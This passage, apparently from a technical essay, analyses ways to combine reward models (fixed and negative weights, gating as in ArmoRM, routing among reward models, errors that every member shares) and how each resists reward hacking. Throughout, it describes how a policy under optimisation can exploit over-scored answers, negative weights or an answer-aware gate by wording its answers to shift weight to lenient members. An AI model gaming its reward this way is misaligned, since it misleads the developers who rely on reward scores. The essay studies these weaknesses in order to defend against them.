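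Take two reward models whose errors average zero, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w² · s₁² + (1 − w)² · s₂² + 2w(1 − w) · ρ · s₁ · s₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the first model:

w = (s₂² − ρ · s₁ · s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ · s₁ · s₂)

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.2. The formula then gives w = 1.95/2.65, or about 0.74, and the combined error has a variance of 0.815. The plain average has a variance of 0.9625, only slightly below the first model's own variance of 1.

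With a correlation of 0.8, w rises to 1.24 and the second model gets a weight of −0.24. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives the general condition: with two members, one weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.67 here. The second model's score is then useful mainly for measuring the error that both models make, and the formula subtracts part of that error. This reduces the variance to 0.953. If the weights can't be negative, the best choice is to drop the second model, which gives a variance of 1. The plain average is much worse, with a variance of 1.41.

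Liu does not require the weights to be non-negative. A negative weight may be harmless in forecasting, because airline passengers do not respond to the forecast, but a policy does respond to its reward. With a weight of −0.24 on the second model, an answer gains nearly a point if that model's score for it falls by 4 and the first model's score stays the same. Training would therefore encourage answers that the second model scores unusually low, whatever the reason for the low score. The labelled cases may contain no such answers, so the fit may not reveal this problem.

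Statisticians arrived at non-negative weights for a different reason, which was to avoid fitting noise. Stacked regression, which Leo Breiman developed in 1996 from an idea by David Wolpert, fits a weighted sum of several prediction models to data the models have not seen. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) recounts that unconstrained weights often fitted the noise because models that predict the same thing are highly correlated. Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on forbidding negative ones. Ting and Witten (1999) describe this constraint as crucial for doing better than the single best model.

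Non-negative weights that sum to one also keep the combined score between the lowest and highest member scores. This is valuable for an ensemble of reward models because an answer's combined score cannot exceed the highest score any member gives it. CART's rule that the weights sum to one does not guarantee this on its own.

### Specialists that fail on different cases

The two-member formula assumes that errors average zero, which suits random noise better than reward hacking, where the policy exploits over-scores. Suppose there are four equally frequent kinds of rare case, and an ensemble has three members that each specialise in a different kind. This ensemble looks ideal by CART's standard. Each member scores its own kind correctly and every other kind 2 points too high, so all three over-score the fourth kind.

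| Over-score on | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Second kind | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Third kind | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Fourth kind | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean squared error | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

For weights that sum to one, the mean squared error is

1 + (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + (1 − w₃)²

The error is smallest when the three weights are equal, even if negative weights are allowed. CART's fit can therefore do no better than the plain average, which reduces the error only from 3 to 2.33. On each of the first three kinds of input, one member has the right score, but the other two raise the sum.

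Errors cancel in a sum only when they have opposite signs, so it is not enough for members to err in different places. If one member's errors on two kinds of case were +2 and −2 and another's were −2 and +2, their average would be exactly right on both. The specialists in the table have no opposite errors, so averaging only reduces each over-score by mixing in one member's correct score. Using each specialist only where it is right would require weights that change with the prompt.

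Dilution can still change which answer wins, for better or worse. Suppose a rare answer of each kind competes with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and all members score the ordinary answer correctly. If the rare answer is really 1.5 points worse, member 1 alone ranks it higher on three of the four kinds, because an over-score of 2 exceeds the deficit. The average makes this mistake only on the fourth kind. If the rare answer is only 1 point worse, member 1 still makes the mistake on three kinds, but the average makes it on all four, because even on a specialist's own kind, the other two members' over-scores raise the average by more than 1 point.

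Forecasters can correct predictions that are all too high by adding a constant to the weighted sum. *Improved methods of combining forecasts* compared ways of combining forecasts of hog prices, and found it best to include such a constant and to let the weights sum to any number. In the example above, subtracting 1.5 from the average would reduce the mean squared error from 2.33 to 0.08, but the rare answer would win exactly as often as before, because the constant lowers both its score and its ordinary competitor's equally. A low squared error on rare cases alone is therefore poor evidence that an ensemble resists reward hacking. The labelled set also needs ordinary answers to the same prompts, and the weights should be fitted to the differences between these and the rare answers.

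Letting the weights sum to a different number would not help much either. Halving all the weights doesn't change which answers best-of-n picks. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as doubling the penalty strength λ, which developers already set directly.

### Fitted weights and equal weights

In forecasting, the plain average has proved surprisingly hard to beat. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that Bates and Granger's optimal weights perform poorly in practice, and traces the name "forecast combination puzzle" to Stock and Watson (2004). Claeskens and colleagues attribute the puzzle to having to estimate the weights. Bates and Granger's formula gives the best weights if one knows the variances and correlations of the forecast errors, but in practice one has to estimate them. The estimated weights vary from sample to sample, which adds error.

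In the two-member example with a correlation of 0.2, estimating the weight adds 2.65 times the estimate's variance to the variance of the combined error, provided the estimate is right on average and independent of the new errors. The 2.65 is the variance of the difference between the two members' errors. The best weight gives a variance 0.147 lower than the plain average does, so the fitted weight is worse than the plain average once its standard error exceeds about 0.24. With exact labels, about six labelled answers are enough to bring the standard error below that, so fitting a weight for two members poses little difficulty.

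Larger ensembles with noisy labels are much more demanding. A standard approximation for least squares puts the added error at

(k − 1)/n × (lowest achievable error variance + label noise variance)

for k members and n labelled answers. Suppose there are ten members, the best mixture has an error variance of 0.815, and human ratings miss the deserved score by 2 points on average, which is a noise variance of about 4. With 100 labelled answers the added error is 0.43. If the ideal weights would again gain 0.147 over the plain average, it takes about 300 labelled answers just to break even. That number may be easy to reach for rare cases as a whole, but hardly for each kind separately.

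Claeskens and colleagues also discuss earlier advice to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance, since estimating fewer quantities adds less noise. In the example this gives the first model a weight of 0.69. The resulting variance is 0.820 when the correlation is 0.2, almost as good as the optimum, but 1.20 when the correlation is 0.8, clearly worse than using the first model alone. The advice therefore suits models with nearly independent errors, which reward models trained on similar data are unlikely to have. A safer compromise would be to penalise unequal weights, so that the fit departs from the plain average only where the labels clearly support doing so.

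Results for reward models and language-model judges are mixed. *BaseReward* (2025) combined two reward models for prompts with text and images. The plain average scored 82.6 on benchmarks with images and 80.7 on text-only benchmarks. Weighting the models by their accuracy on 1,000 validation examples gave 81.2 and 77.6, and weighting them by how far apart they scored the two answers gave 80.4 and 77.7. Neither method minimises the mixture's error, so this is a weak test of least squares. The large gap between accuracy weights and the plain average is also odd, since two models of similar accuracy would get nearly equal weights. Something other than the weights, such as the scaling of the scores, may have differed.

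Unequal weights did better in two other studies. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined six language-model judges on ten pairings of dataset and rating scale. Fixed weights based on the sizes and correlations of the judges' errors gave an average rank correlation of 0.341 with human labels, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. However, the best single judge for each pairing also reached 0.341. This is a demanding comparison because that judge was chosen with hindsight, but the result does not show that combining the judges with fixed weights was worth the extra computation.

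In the other study, Li and colleagues weighted ten scores from one reward model, each for a different safety rule. They gave less weight to rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale, because they had found that these rules agreed less with human choices. This raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. The method doesn't fit its weights to preference labels, so it mostly avoids the sampling noise that affects fitted weights. But it weights rules within one model, and the same measure might give a specialist in a rare case a low weight for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

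### Average error and the worst kind of case

Liu's fit minimises the average error over the labelled rare cases, so the weights depend on how many examples of each kind the set contains. Suppose 90% of the set is one kind and 10% is another. Member A scores the first kind correctly and the second 3 points too high. Member B scores the first kind 1 point too high and the second correctly.

Equal weights give the lowest average squared error, 0.45, with over-scores of 0.5 on the first kind and 1.5 on the second. Minimising the error on whichever kind is worst instead gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75, and the over-score is then 0.75 on both kinds. This halves the largest over-score but raises the average squared error to 0.56.

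The second criterion seems better suited to reward hacking, because optimisation can make a kind of answer common even if it was rare in the labelled set. Squared error also penalises scores that are 2 points too low and 2 points too high equally, although optimisation pushes the policy only towards answers that are scored too high.

Minimising the worst error requires someone to divide the rare cases into kinds, and a kind that nobody thought of gets no protection. Small groups also make the worst error hard to identify. If 50 kinds have equal true error and ten labelled answers each, chance alone will typically make the worst of them look more than twice as bad as the average, and the weights would then respond to noise. In the earlier example with three specialists, every member over-scores the fourth kind by 2, so the worst error is 2 under any non-negative weights and can't be used to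 choose between them.

### An audit of six ways to combine five reward models

The closest test of Liu's fit is an audit by Afrin and Shihab. They formed all 31 possible ensembles of five reward models from three model families, counting single models as ensembles. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Afrin and Shihab used 120 problems to fit the combination rules, 80 for a separate statistical check and 120 for the final test. An answer counted as good if its final number was correct, so the labels did not depend on another reward model.

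One of the six rules, which is close to CART's, chose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise the estimated variance of the combined error. The others were the plain average, the lowest of the five scores, the average minus a penalty for disagreement, CARE (a method meant to model hidden influences shared by the judges), and the single reward model that looked best before the test. Each rule picked one of the 32 answers to each test problem.

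| Rule | Correct answers picked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Minimum-variance weights | 10.8% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| Average minus disagreement penalty | 10.8% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| CARE | 9.2% | 4.2% to 14.2% |
| Best single model | 7.5% | 3.3% to 12.5% |

The fitted weights picked 13 correct answers and the plain average picked 12. Comparing the two problem by problem, Afrin and Shihab estimated the difference at 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.2. No rule was clearly better or worse than the plain average. However, the audit does not show that fitted weights are useless, because the interval includes a gain of four points, which would be large relative to a baseline of 10%.

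Combining models helped somewhat. The plain average of all five picked correct answers 2.8 points more often than single models did on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The best single model did 2.5 points worse than the plain average, but this difference is less clear because the interval runs from 6.7 points worse to 0.8 better.

The ensembles had a clearer effect on inflated scores. Afrin and Shihab measured how far the score of the chosen answer exceeded its quality, after removing offsets between problems. On their scale, the plain average of five models reduced this excess by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139) compared with single models. The minimum-variance weights reduced it by 0.126, but their advantage over the plain average was again within the margin of error. A less inflated score does not guarantee a better choice, and the gain in correct answers here was small.

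These results come from one task and one weak answer-writing model, which solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. Even a perfect selector would have found a correct answer for only 37% of the test problems, so the comparison between rules depends on a few dozen problems. Three of the five reward models are versions of the same base model, which limits how different their errors can be. Most importantly for CART, the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same kind of problem and did not separate rare cases from common ones.

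## Letting the weights change with the prompt

Averaging helped little in the example with three specialists and four kinds of rare case, because fixed weights include each specialist's score even on inputs where that specialist is inaccurate. If a rule could recognise each kind and use only the right specialist, the over-score would be zero on three kinds and 2 on the fourth, where every specialist is wrong. The mean squared error would fall from 2.33 to 1.

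Gating means choosing the mixture weights separately for each prompt, usually with a small trained network. With q for the prompt and A for the answer, the combined score becomes

R(q, A) = w₁(q) · r₁(q, A) + w₂(q) · r₂(q, A) + … + wₖ(q) · rₖ(q, A)

The weights still sum to one for each prompt. Liu fits a single set of weights, so gating would be an addition to CART.

Because the weights depend only on the prompt, two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, and the members' arbitrary zero points cancel when we compare the answers. If the weights also depended on the answer, these zero points could change the comparison. Suppose member 1's scores centre on 5 and member 2's on 0. An answer that shifts 0.3 of the weight from member 2 to member 1 would then gain about 1.5 points, even though neither member scores it higher.

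### ArmoRM's gating network

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a gated reward model that combines 19 scores. A single network computes all of them, so they are much more closely related than scores from separate reward models would be.

The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on comparisons and kept it fixed. For each prompt and answer, this model produces a long vector, which a linear layer turns into the 19 scores. The researchers fitted the layer by least squares to ratings from eight datasets. Some scores stand for general qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, one stands for safety, and five concern code. Most scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple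 that removed the correlation on a reference dataset.

The gate is a network with three hidden layers. Its input is the fixed model's vector at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, which requires no extra computation. The gate produces 19 numbers, and a softmax turns them into positive weights by raising e to each number and dividing each result by the total of the results. With three scores instead of 19, outputs of 1, 0 and 0 would give weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

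To train the gate, Wang and colleagues used about a million comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss, adjusting only the gate and an overall scale factor. Let dᵢ be the amount by which score i favours the preferred answer, and D the same amount for the combined score. Differentiating the loss shows that each comparison pushes the gate's output for score i up or down in proportion to

wᵢ · (dᵢ − D)

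Suppose three scores have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and favour the preferred answer by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05. Then the combined margin D is 0.08, and the pushes are proportional to 0.06, −0.054 and −0.006. The third score loses weight although it ranked the answers correctly, because its margin was smaller than D. Because of the factor wᵢ, a score with a weight near zero gains hardly any weight, even on a comparison it alone gets right. Neither effect helps a specialist that is useful only on a few rare prompts.

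ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult conversations and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues did not compare the gate with fixed weights, so the gain may come partly or mostly from the additional ratings and the correction for verbosity. Newer reward models have since scored higher on the same benchmark.

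In a direct successor, *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) predicted a distribution for each quality instead of a single score, and mixed the distributions with a gate trained in the same way. This raised the average over RewardBench's four main categories from 90.8 to 91.2, but the comparison again does not measure the effect of gating.

A little evidence comes from inside ArmoRM. Nadaf recorded the layer at which half of the final score difference between two answers had built up. In Skywork-Reward, which has no gate, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for every category of comparison. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more between pairs. Nadaf plausibly attributes the difference to the gate, but the models also differ in training data and in what they were trained to predict.

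### Whether ArmoRM's scores match their labels

*Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the documentation that Wang and colleagues published with ArmoRM, includes a worked example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The gate gives the largest weight, 0.199, to the score for code complexity. Either the gate weighted the scores badly, or that score measures something broader than its label suggests.

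The second-largest weight in the example is −0.109, on verbosity. The gate cannot produce negative weights, but the verbosity correction introduces them afterwards. If the verbosity score falls by 0.2 and nothing else changes, the answer gains 0.022 points. That is not negligible, because Nadaf found that ArmoRM's scores for the better and the worse answer differ by only 0.02 to 0.10 points on average.

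An informal audit posted online compared the 19 scores with human judgements on three datasets. Some of the names it uses, such as "engagement" and "harmlessness", are not among ArmoRM's labels, so many of its results cannot be matched to a score with confidence. The five names that do match are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On a general dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, each of these five scores was higher for the preferred answer only 38% to 47% of the time. On pairs selected to differ mainly in the named quality, the verbosity score agreed with human ratings 95% of the time, the complexity score 86%, and the other three only about 65% to 67%.

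The low figures on the general dataset do not show that the labels are wrong, since people often prefer a shorter or simpler answer. The second test is fairer and supports the labels for verbosity and complexity. It supports the helpfulness label much less, because several other scores predicted the more helpful answer better than the helpfulness score did. A developer who reads ArmoRM's weights as an explanation of its verdicts could therefore be misled. For CART, this means that a member's label is poor evidence of what it specialises in.

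### Experts inside a single reward model

A mixture-of-experts network contains several alternative versions of some of its parts, called experts, and a router that selects among them. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) applied this idea to reward models at two levels because training one model on several tasks caused the tasks to interfere with each other. A reward model trained only on role-play comparisons judged 56.7% of role-play pairs correctly, but one trained on role-play, small talk and text writing together judged only 52.0% of them correctly. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

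In DMoERM, a fixed classifier first assigns the input to one of five tasks, each with its own reward model. Within a task, several experts each learn to judge one ability, such as empathy in role-play. The experts are small trained additions to the task's reward model, and a commercial language model supplied their training labels. A small network then combines the experts' internal vectors instead of their final scores, so an expert's influence can change with the answer as well as the prompt.

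DMoERM agreed with human judgements 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the other methods in the comparison. On role-play, accuracy rose from 56% after ordinary training to 68% after the experts were added and combined. Quan ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples and judged the chosen answers with a larger reward model. Several conventional ensembles chose worse answers as n grew, while DMoERM remained stable beyond 8,000 samples. But this test used only the role-play experts, so it did not evaluate the router between tasks. Training the experts for one task took about eight times as long as training a single reward model.

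A more recent design uses gating only during training. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies certain layers of a language model into eight experts. One expert is always active with a weight of 0.75, and a router divides the remaining 0.25 among two, four or six of the others for each word or word fragment. After training on comparisons, Fu and Xue average the experts' parameters into one ordinary reward model. They fit the averaging weights on 1,000 comparisons, keeping the always-active expert's weight at 0.75. The finished model runs as fast as a conventional one, whereas the version with the router takes 2.4 times as long and an ensemble of four reward models takes four times as long.

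With six active experts and a 1.1-billion-parameter base, the merged model judged 57.6% of helpfulness comparisons correctly. An average of four reward models reached 55.0%, and a single conventional one reached 44.6%. The single model did worse than guessing, which would give 50%, so a large part of the merged model's gain over it comes from a very weak baseline. A policy trained against the merged model won 22.0% of comparisons with a policy trained against the four-model average, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. When the merged model had four active experts, the policy trained against it lost more often than it won.

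Fu and Xue merge the experts partly because they expect a policy to exploit any expert that the router keeps choosing. Their results are mixed. They trained policies against merged and unmerged versions and graded the policies' answers with a larger reward model. With four active experts, the policy trained against the merged version got higher grades earlier and then held fairly steady. With six, its grades peaked higher but then declined, while those of the policy trained against the unmerged version generally kept rising. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may also have missed some of the exploitation.

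### Routing among separate reward models

Developers can also keep the reward models separate and use only one for each judgement, which takes less computation than running them all. *LASeR* (2024) treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. The algorithm tries different reward models during training, gets feedback only on the one it picked, and gradually picks those that worked well more often.

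Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, point out that LASeR picks one reward model for a whole batch of prompts and starts with no information about the reward models' strengths. Their router chooses among four reward models for each pair of answers. They first recorded which of the four judged each of about 50,000 labelled pairs correctly, then trained a small language model to predict this from the prompt and both answers. During the policy's training, the router keeps a probability distribution over each reward model's usefulness. For every pair, it draws a value from each distribution, uses the reward model with the highest value, and updates that model's distribution according to how useful it proved.

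Wu and Lu trained policies with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the answer the reward model picked relative to the other answer. The policy trained with their router scored 63.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, compared with 61.9 for the best single reward model, 60.8 for a majority vote and 60.5 for LASeR. On four other benchmarks, the router's lead over the best single model was between 0.4 and 2.5 points. The largest lead, on MT-Bench, amounts to two of that benchmark's 80 questions.

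The test that measures the router's choices directly, before any online learning, is more informative about rare cases. The first row below uses pairs from the same source as some of the training data. The other rows use pairs from RewardBench 2, which was not in the router's training data. Each figure is the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Test pairs | Best single model for that row | Random choice of model | Trained router |
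|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 81.4 | 79.8 | 90.3 |
| New source: factuality | 84.3 | 79.9 | 84.9 |
| New source: precise instructions | 70.9 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| New source: mathematics | 90.1 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| New source: safety | 97.6 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| New source: staying on topic | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| New source: all pairs | 87.7 | 84.5 | 87.9 |

The router beat the best single model by almost 9 points on familiar data, but by only 0.3 points on new data. The reward models had different strengths on the new data, where three different ones led in the five categories, but the router often failed to pick the right one. On precise instructions, it did no better than choosing at random. Using the best reward model for each category would have beaten the router in four of the five, although that comparison relies on hindsight.

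Updating the router during training helped only slightly. When Wu and Lu replayed the 2,939 new pairs as if they were training data, the updates raised the router's accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%. Online learning without the earlier training on labelled pairs reached 85.7%, which is worse than always using the best single model.

The payoff may be part of the reason. It is the negative of the policy's loss on the pair, which is low when the reward model picks the answer that training has already made relatively more probable under the policy. If the policy has moved towards answer A by one unit on the scale of the loss, the payoff before rescaling is −0.31 for a reward model that picks A and −1.31 for one that picks B, whichever answer is better. The router could therefore learn to favour reward models whose choices match the policy's existing habits, including its bad habits.

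Better judgements on such tests also do not guarantee a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n performance well, and that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning.

### Rare prompts and exploitable gates

A gate needs examples of a rare case to learn which member handles it well. With a million comparisons, as in ArmoRM, a kind of prompt that appears once in 100,000 provides about ten examples. The members probably had little training on these prompts too, so the shortage of data that limits them also limits the gate.

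The four-kinds example shows roughly how reliable a gate must be. Suppose the gate uses one specialist at a time, picks the right one for a share s of the inputs in the first three kinds, and picks one of the other two otherwise. The mean squared error is then 4 − 3s, which is lower than the plain average's 2.33 only if s exceeds 0.56. Choosing at random would give an s of 0.33. A gate that spreads its weight across the specialists does not need to be as reliable. If it always gives the right specialist a weight of w, the error is 1 + 3(1 − w)², so any w above one third improves on the plain average. A sensible gate would therefore return to nearly equal weights on unfamiliar prompts. ArmoRM's training loss does not enforce this, because it covers only the prompts in the training data.

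A gate that takes only the prompt as input can't detect a strange answer to an ordinary question, which is the kind of rare input that a policy under optimisation tends to produce. Giving the gate the answer as well would address this, but the policy could then influence the weights through its wording. It could learn to write answers that shift weight to a lenient reward model, or to one whose scores have a higher zero point. The policy can have some influence even on a prompt-only gate, since the prompt in a long conversation includes the policy's earlier answers.

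Concentrating the weight on one member can also make errors larger. If one of three members scores an answer 3 points too high and the other two are right, the plain average is 1 point too high. A gate that puts all its weight on the mistaken member gives a score 3 points too high. Gating therefore loses some of an ensemble's protection against one member's errors, and it depends on the gate choosing the right member.

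### The limit on any router

Even a perfect router cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of such questions, no method that outputs one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of all questions (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). This limit applies to both routers and majority votes.

The same holds for reward models that compare two answers. If every member gives the worse answer the higher score, so does every weighted sum with non-negative weights that depend only on the prompt. With more than two answers, a weighted sum can sometimes pick one that no member would pick alone. For example, if one member scores three answers 3, 0 and 2, and another scores them 0, 3 and 2, their average picks the third answer.

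Chen measured β for language models that answer questions, not for reward models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model solved 83.6%, so perfect routing could have added 11.2 percentage points. On difficult programming problems, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63, or 7.9%.

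How often every model failed depended heavily on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions and had a panel of language models grade the replies, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With many models and few options, one model will often pick the right answer by luck. A comparison between two answers is multiple choice with only two options, so a low β among reward models could also partly reflect lucky guesses, which no router can reliably identify.

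Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to determine β. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair shares 10 errors. If all three fail on the same 10 questions and each fails alone on 10 others, β is 10%. If each pair shares a different 10, the three never all fail on the same question, and β is zero. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted joint failure on 2.1% of problems, less than half the actual rate. The underestimate grew with the number of models, so checking reward models for shared errors two at a time could make a large ensemble look safer than it is.

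Chen's routers fell far short of perfect routing, which would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7% on a mix of easier benchmarks with 15 models. The best of the four learned routers captured about 9% of that gain, with an interval that includes zero, and two did worse than always using the best model. Chen concludes that the prompt contains little information about which model will be right when the leading models disagree. Wu and Lu's router captured 48% of the possible gain on familiar pairs but only 2% on new ones. Perfect routing would have reached 100% accuracy in that test because Wu and Lu had removed every pair that all four reward models judged wrongly.

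Before training a gate, developers can estimate the most it could add to accuracy. They need only the members' predictions on a set of rare comparisons with trusted labels. If the best member is right on 80% of these comparisons and all members are wrong on 15%, even perfect routing between the members' predictions can add no more than 5 points.

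## Why averaging cannot remove an error that all members share

When every member gives the worse answer a higher score, no set of non-negative weights can correct the ranking. A related limit applies to the size of the errors. Write member i's score for an input x as

rᵢ(x) = q(x) + c(x) + uᵢ(x)

Here q(x) is the score that the answer deserves, c(x) is the shared error, which all members make on that answer, and uᵢ(x) is the member-specific error. The combined score is then

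R(x) = q(x) + (w₁ + … + wₖ) · c(x) + w₁ · u₁(x) + … + wₖ · uₖ(x)

Because the weights sum to one, the second term is c(x). The combined score therefore contains the full shared error, whether a developer makes the weights equal, fits them to rare cases or uses a gate to set them for each prompt. Other common rules, such as taking the lowest score, the median, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, don't remove it either. If a shared error adds 2 points to every member's score, it also adds 2 points to each of these results.

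Afrin and Shihab set aside offsets that are the same for every answer to a prompt, because these do not change the ranking. The dangerous shared errors vary between answers to the same prompt, such as an undeserved bonus for length or apologies.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

Suppose that each of k members has an error variance of s², and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρ · s². Taking the mean divides the sum by k and its variance by k², so

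variance of the mean error = [k · s² + k(k − 1) · ρ · s²] / k² = s² · [1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k]

The effective number of members is the number of members with independent errors that would give the same variance. Since k independent errors give s²/k, it equals

k / [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, five members count as 1.67 independent members. Adding more brings this effective number closer to 1/ρ but never above it, so no ensemble with this correlation counts as more than two independent members.

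| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the shared and member-specific errors are independent of each other, with variance C for the shared error and U for each member-specific error, then s² is C + U and ρ is C/(C + U). A correlation of 0.5 means that half of each member's error variance is shared. The mean has an error variance of C + U/k, so adding members shrinks U/k towards zero but doesn't change C.

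If members' errors are negatively correlated, averaging reduces variance more than it would with the same number of independent members, but the correlations in a large ensemble can't be strongly negative on average. The variance of the mean cannot fall below zero, so the average correlation among k members cannot fall below −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two members and −0.25 for five.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with dependent errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Afrin and Shihab estimated that one ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

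The effective number describes only the variance of the mean error. Chen proved that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together, so two ensembles with the same effective number can differ in how often every member is badly wrong.

### Cancelling a shared error with negative weights

There is one exception. Members may respond to the same misleading feature with different strengths, so that member i's error is gᵢ · c(x) + uᵢ(x). The weighted sum then contains

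(w₁ · g₁ + … + wₖ · gₖ) · c(x)

and suitable weights can make the bracket zero. If member 1 has strength 1 and member 2 has strength 2, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 0. The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. An answer that deserves 3 points and contains 1 point of the shared error gets 4 from member 1 and 5 from member 2, and 2 · 4 − 5 is 3.

Fully cancelling the shared error, with weights of 2 and −1, increases the noise from member-specific errors. If those errors are independent and have equal variance U, their combined variance is (2² + 1²) · U = 5U, compared with U for a single member and U/2 for the plain average. Full cancellation therefore beats using member 1 alone only if the shared error's variance is more than 4U. When it is exactly 4U, both options give a total error variance of 5U, while weights of 1.5 and −0.5 cancel only part of the shared error and give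 3.5U.

Cancelling the shared error also amplifies noise much more when members have similar strengths. For strengths of 1 and 1.1, the weights must be 11 and −10, which multiplies the noise variance by 221. A wider range of strengths reduces this amplification. Adding a third member with strength 3 to the original two lowers the multiplier from 5 to 2.33.

Averaging with non-negative weights can't cancel an error that has the same sign in every member, because the average strength of the error lies between the smallest and largest individual strengths. If two members have strengths of 1 and 2, the average can't fall below 1.

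Numerical analysts have long used negative weights to cancel errors, a technique called Richardson extrapolation. Bach (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning*, applied it to methods whose error is roughly proportional to a setting that the user controls. In ridge regression, for example, a small penalty introduces a bias, and doubling the penalty roughly doubles the bias. Subtracting the second result from twice the first therefore removes most of the bias. The user doesn't need to measure the bias, because they already know the ratio of the two penalties.

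Sricharan, Wei and Hero (2012), in *Ensemble estimators for multivariate entropy estimation*, extended this to several biases at once. If each bias's relative strengths across the members are known, weights that sum to one can cancel all the biases as long as there are more members than biases. Of the weights that do this, they chose those with the smallest sum of squares to limit the noise. Even then, exact cancellation could produce too much variance in samples of realistic size, so in their experiments they capped the sum of squares and accepted some remaining bias.

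Developers of reward models do not know the strengths and would have to estimate them from labelled answers. CART's least-squares fit does this implicitly, because it allows negative weights. But the weights are fitted only to shared errors in the labelled cases. Suppose the labels cover padded answers, to which two members respond with strengths 1 and 2, but not fake citations, to which they respond with strengths 2 and 1. Weights of 2 and −1 cancel the error from padding but give the error from fake citations a strength of 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, which is worse than either member alone.

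### What disagreement measures

Developers might hope to detect shared errors by looking at how much the members disagree. A common measure of disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. A shared error of equal strength raises every score and the mean by the same amount, so it drops out of every distance. If the members have the same zero points, the expected disagreement is

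(k − 1)/k · U

which does not contain C at all.

Suppose an answer deserves 3 points. Scores of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 almost agree, but their average is 2 points too high, whereas the average of 1, 3 and 5 is exactly right despite much more disagreement. Disagreement can arise even when members rank the answers identically, because their zero points can differ. Afrin and Shihab's full formula has a further term for this difference.

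A rule that filters out answers on which members disagree can therefore discard difficult answers that the average scores correctly and keep answers that all members overrate. Disagreement is still useful for finding ambiguous prompts or members with unusual scales, but it seems to be a weak guide to total error in practice. Afrin and Shihab recount that in 2022 Gleave and Irving found only a weak relationship between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error, and that choosing examples for labelling by this uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random.

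When members respond to a misleading feature with different strengths, their disagreement contains information about it. The weights 2 and −1 rely on this, since 2r₁ − r₂ equals r₁ − (r₂ − r₁), the first member's score minus the difference between the members. This removes the error if the strengths are 1 and 2. But strengths of 0 and 1 would produce the same difference of 1 point. Member 1 would then be right, and subtracting the difference would make its score 1 point too low. The scores are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

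### Why scores alone cannot identify a shared error

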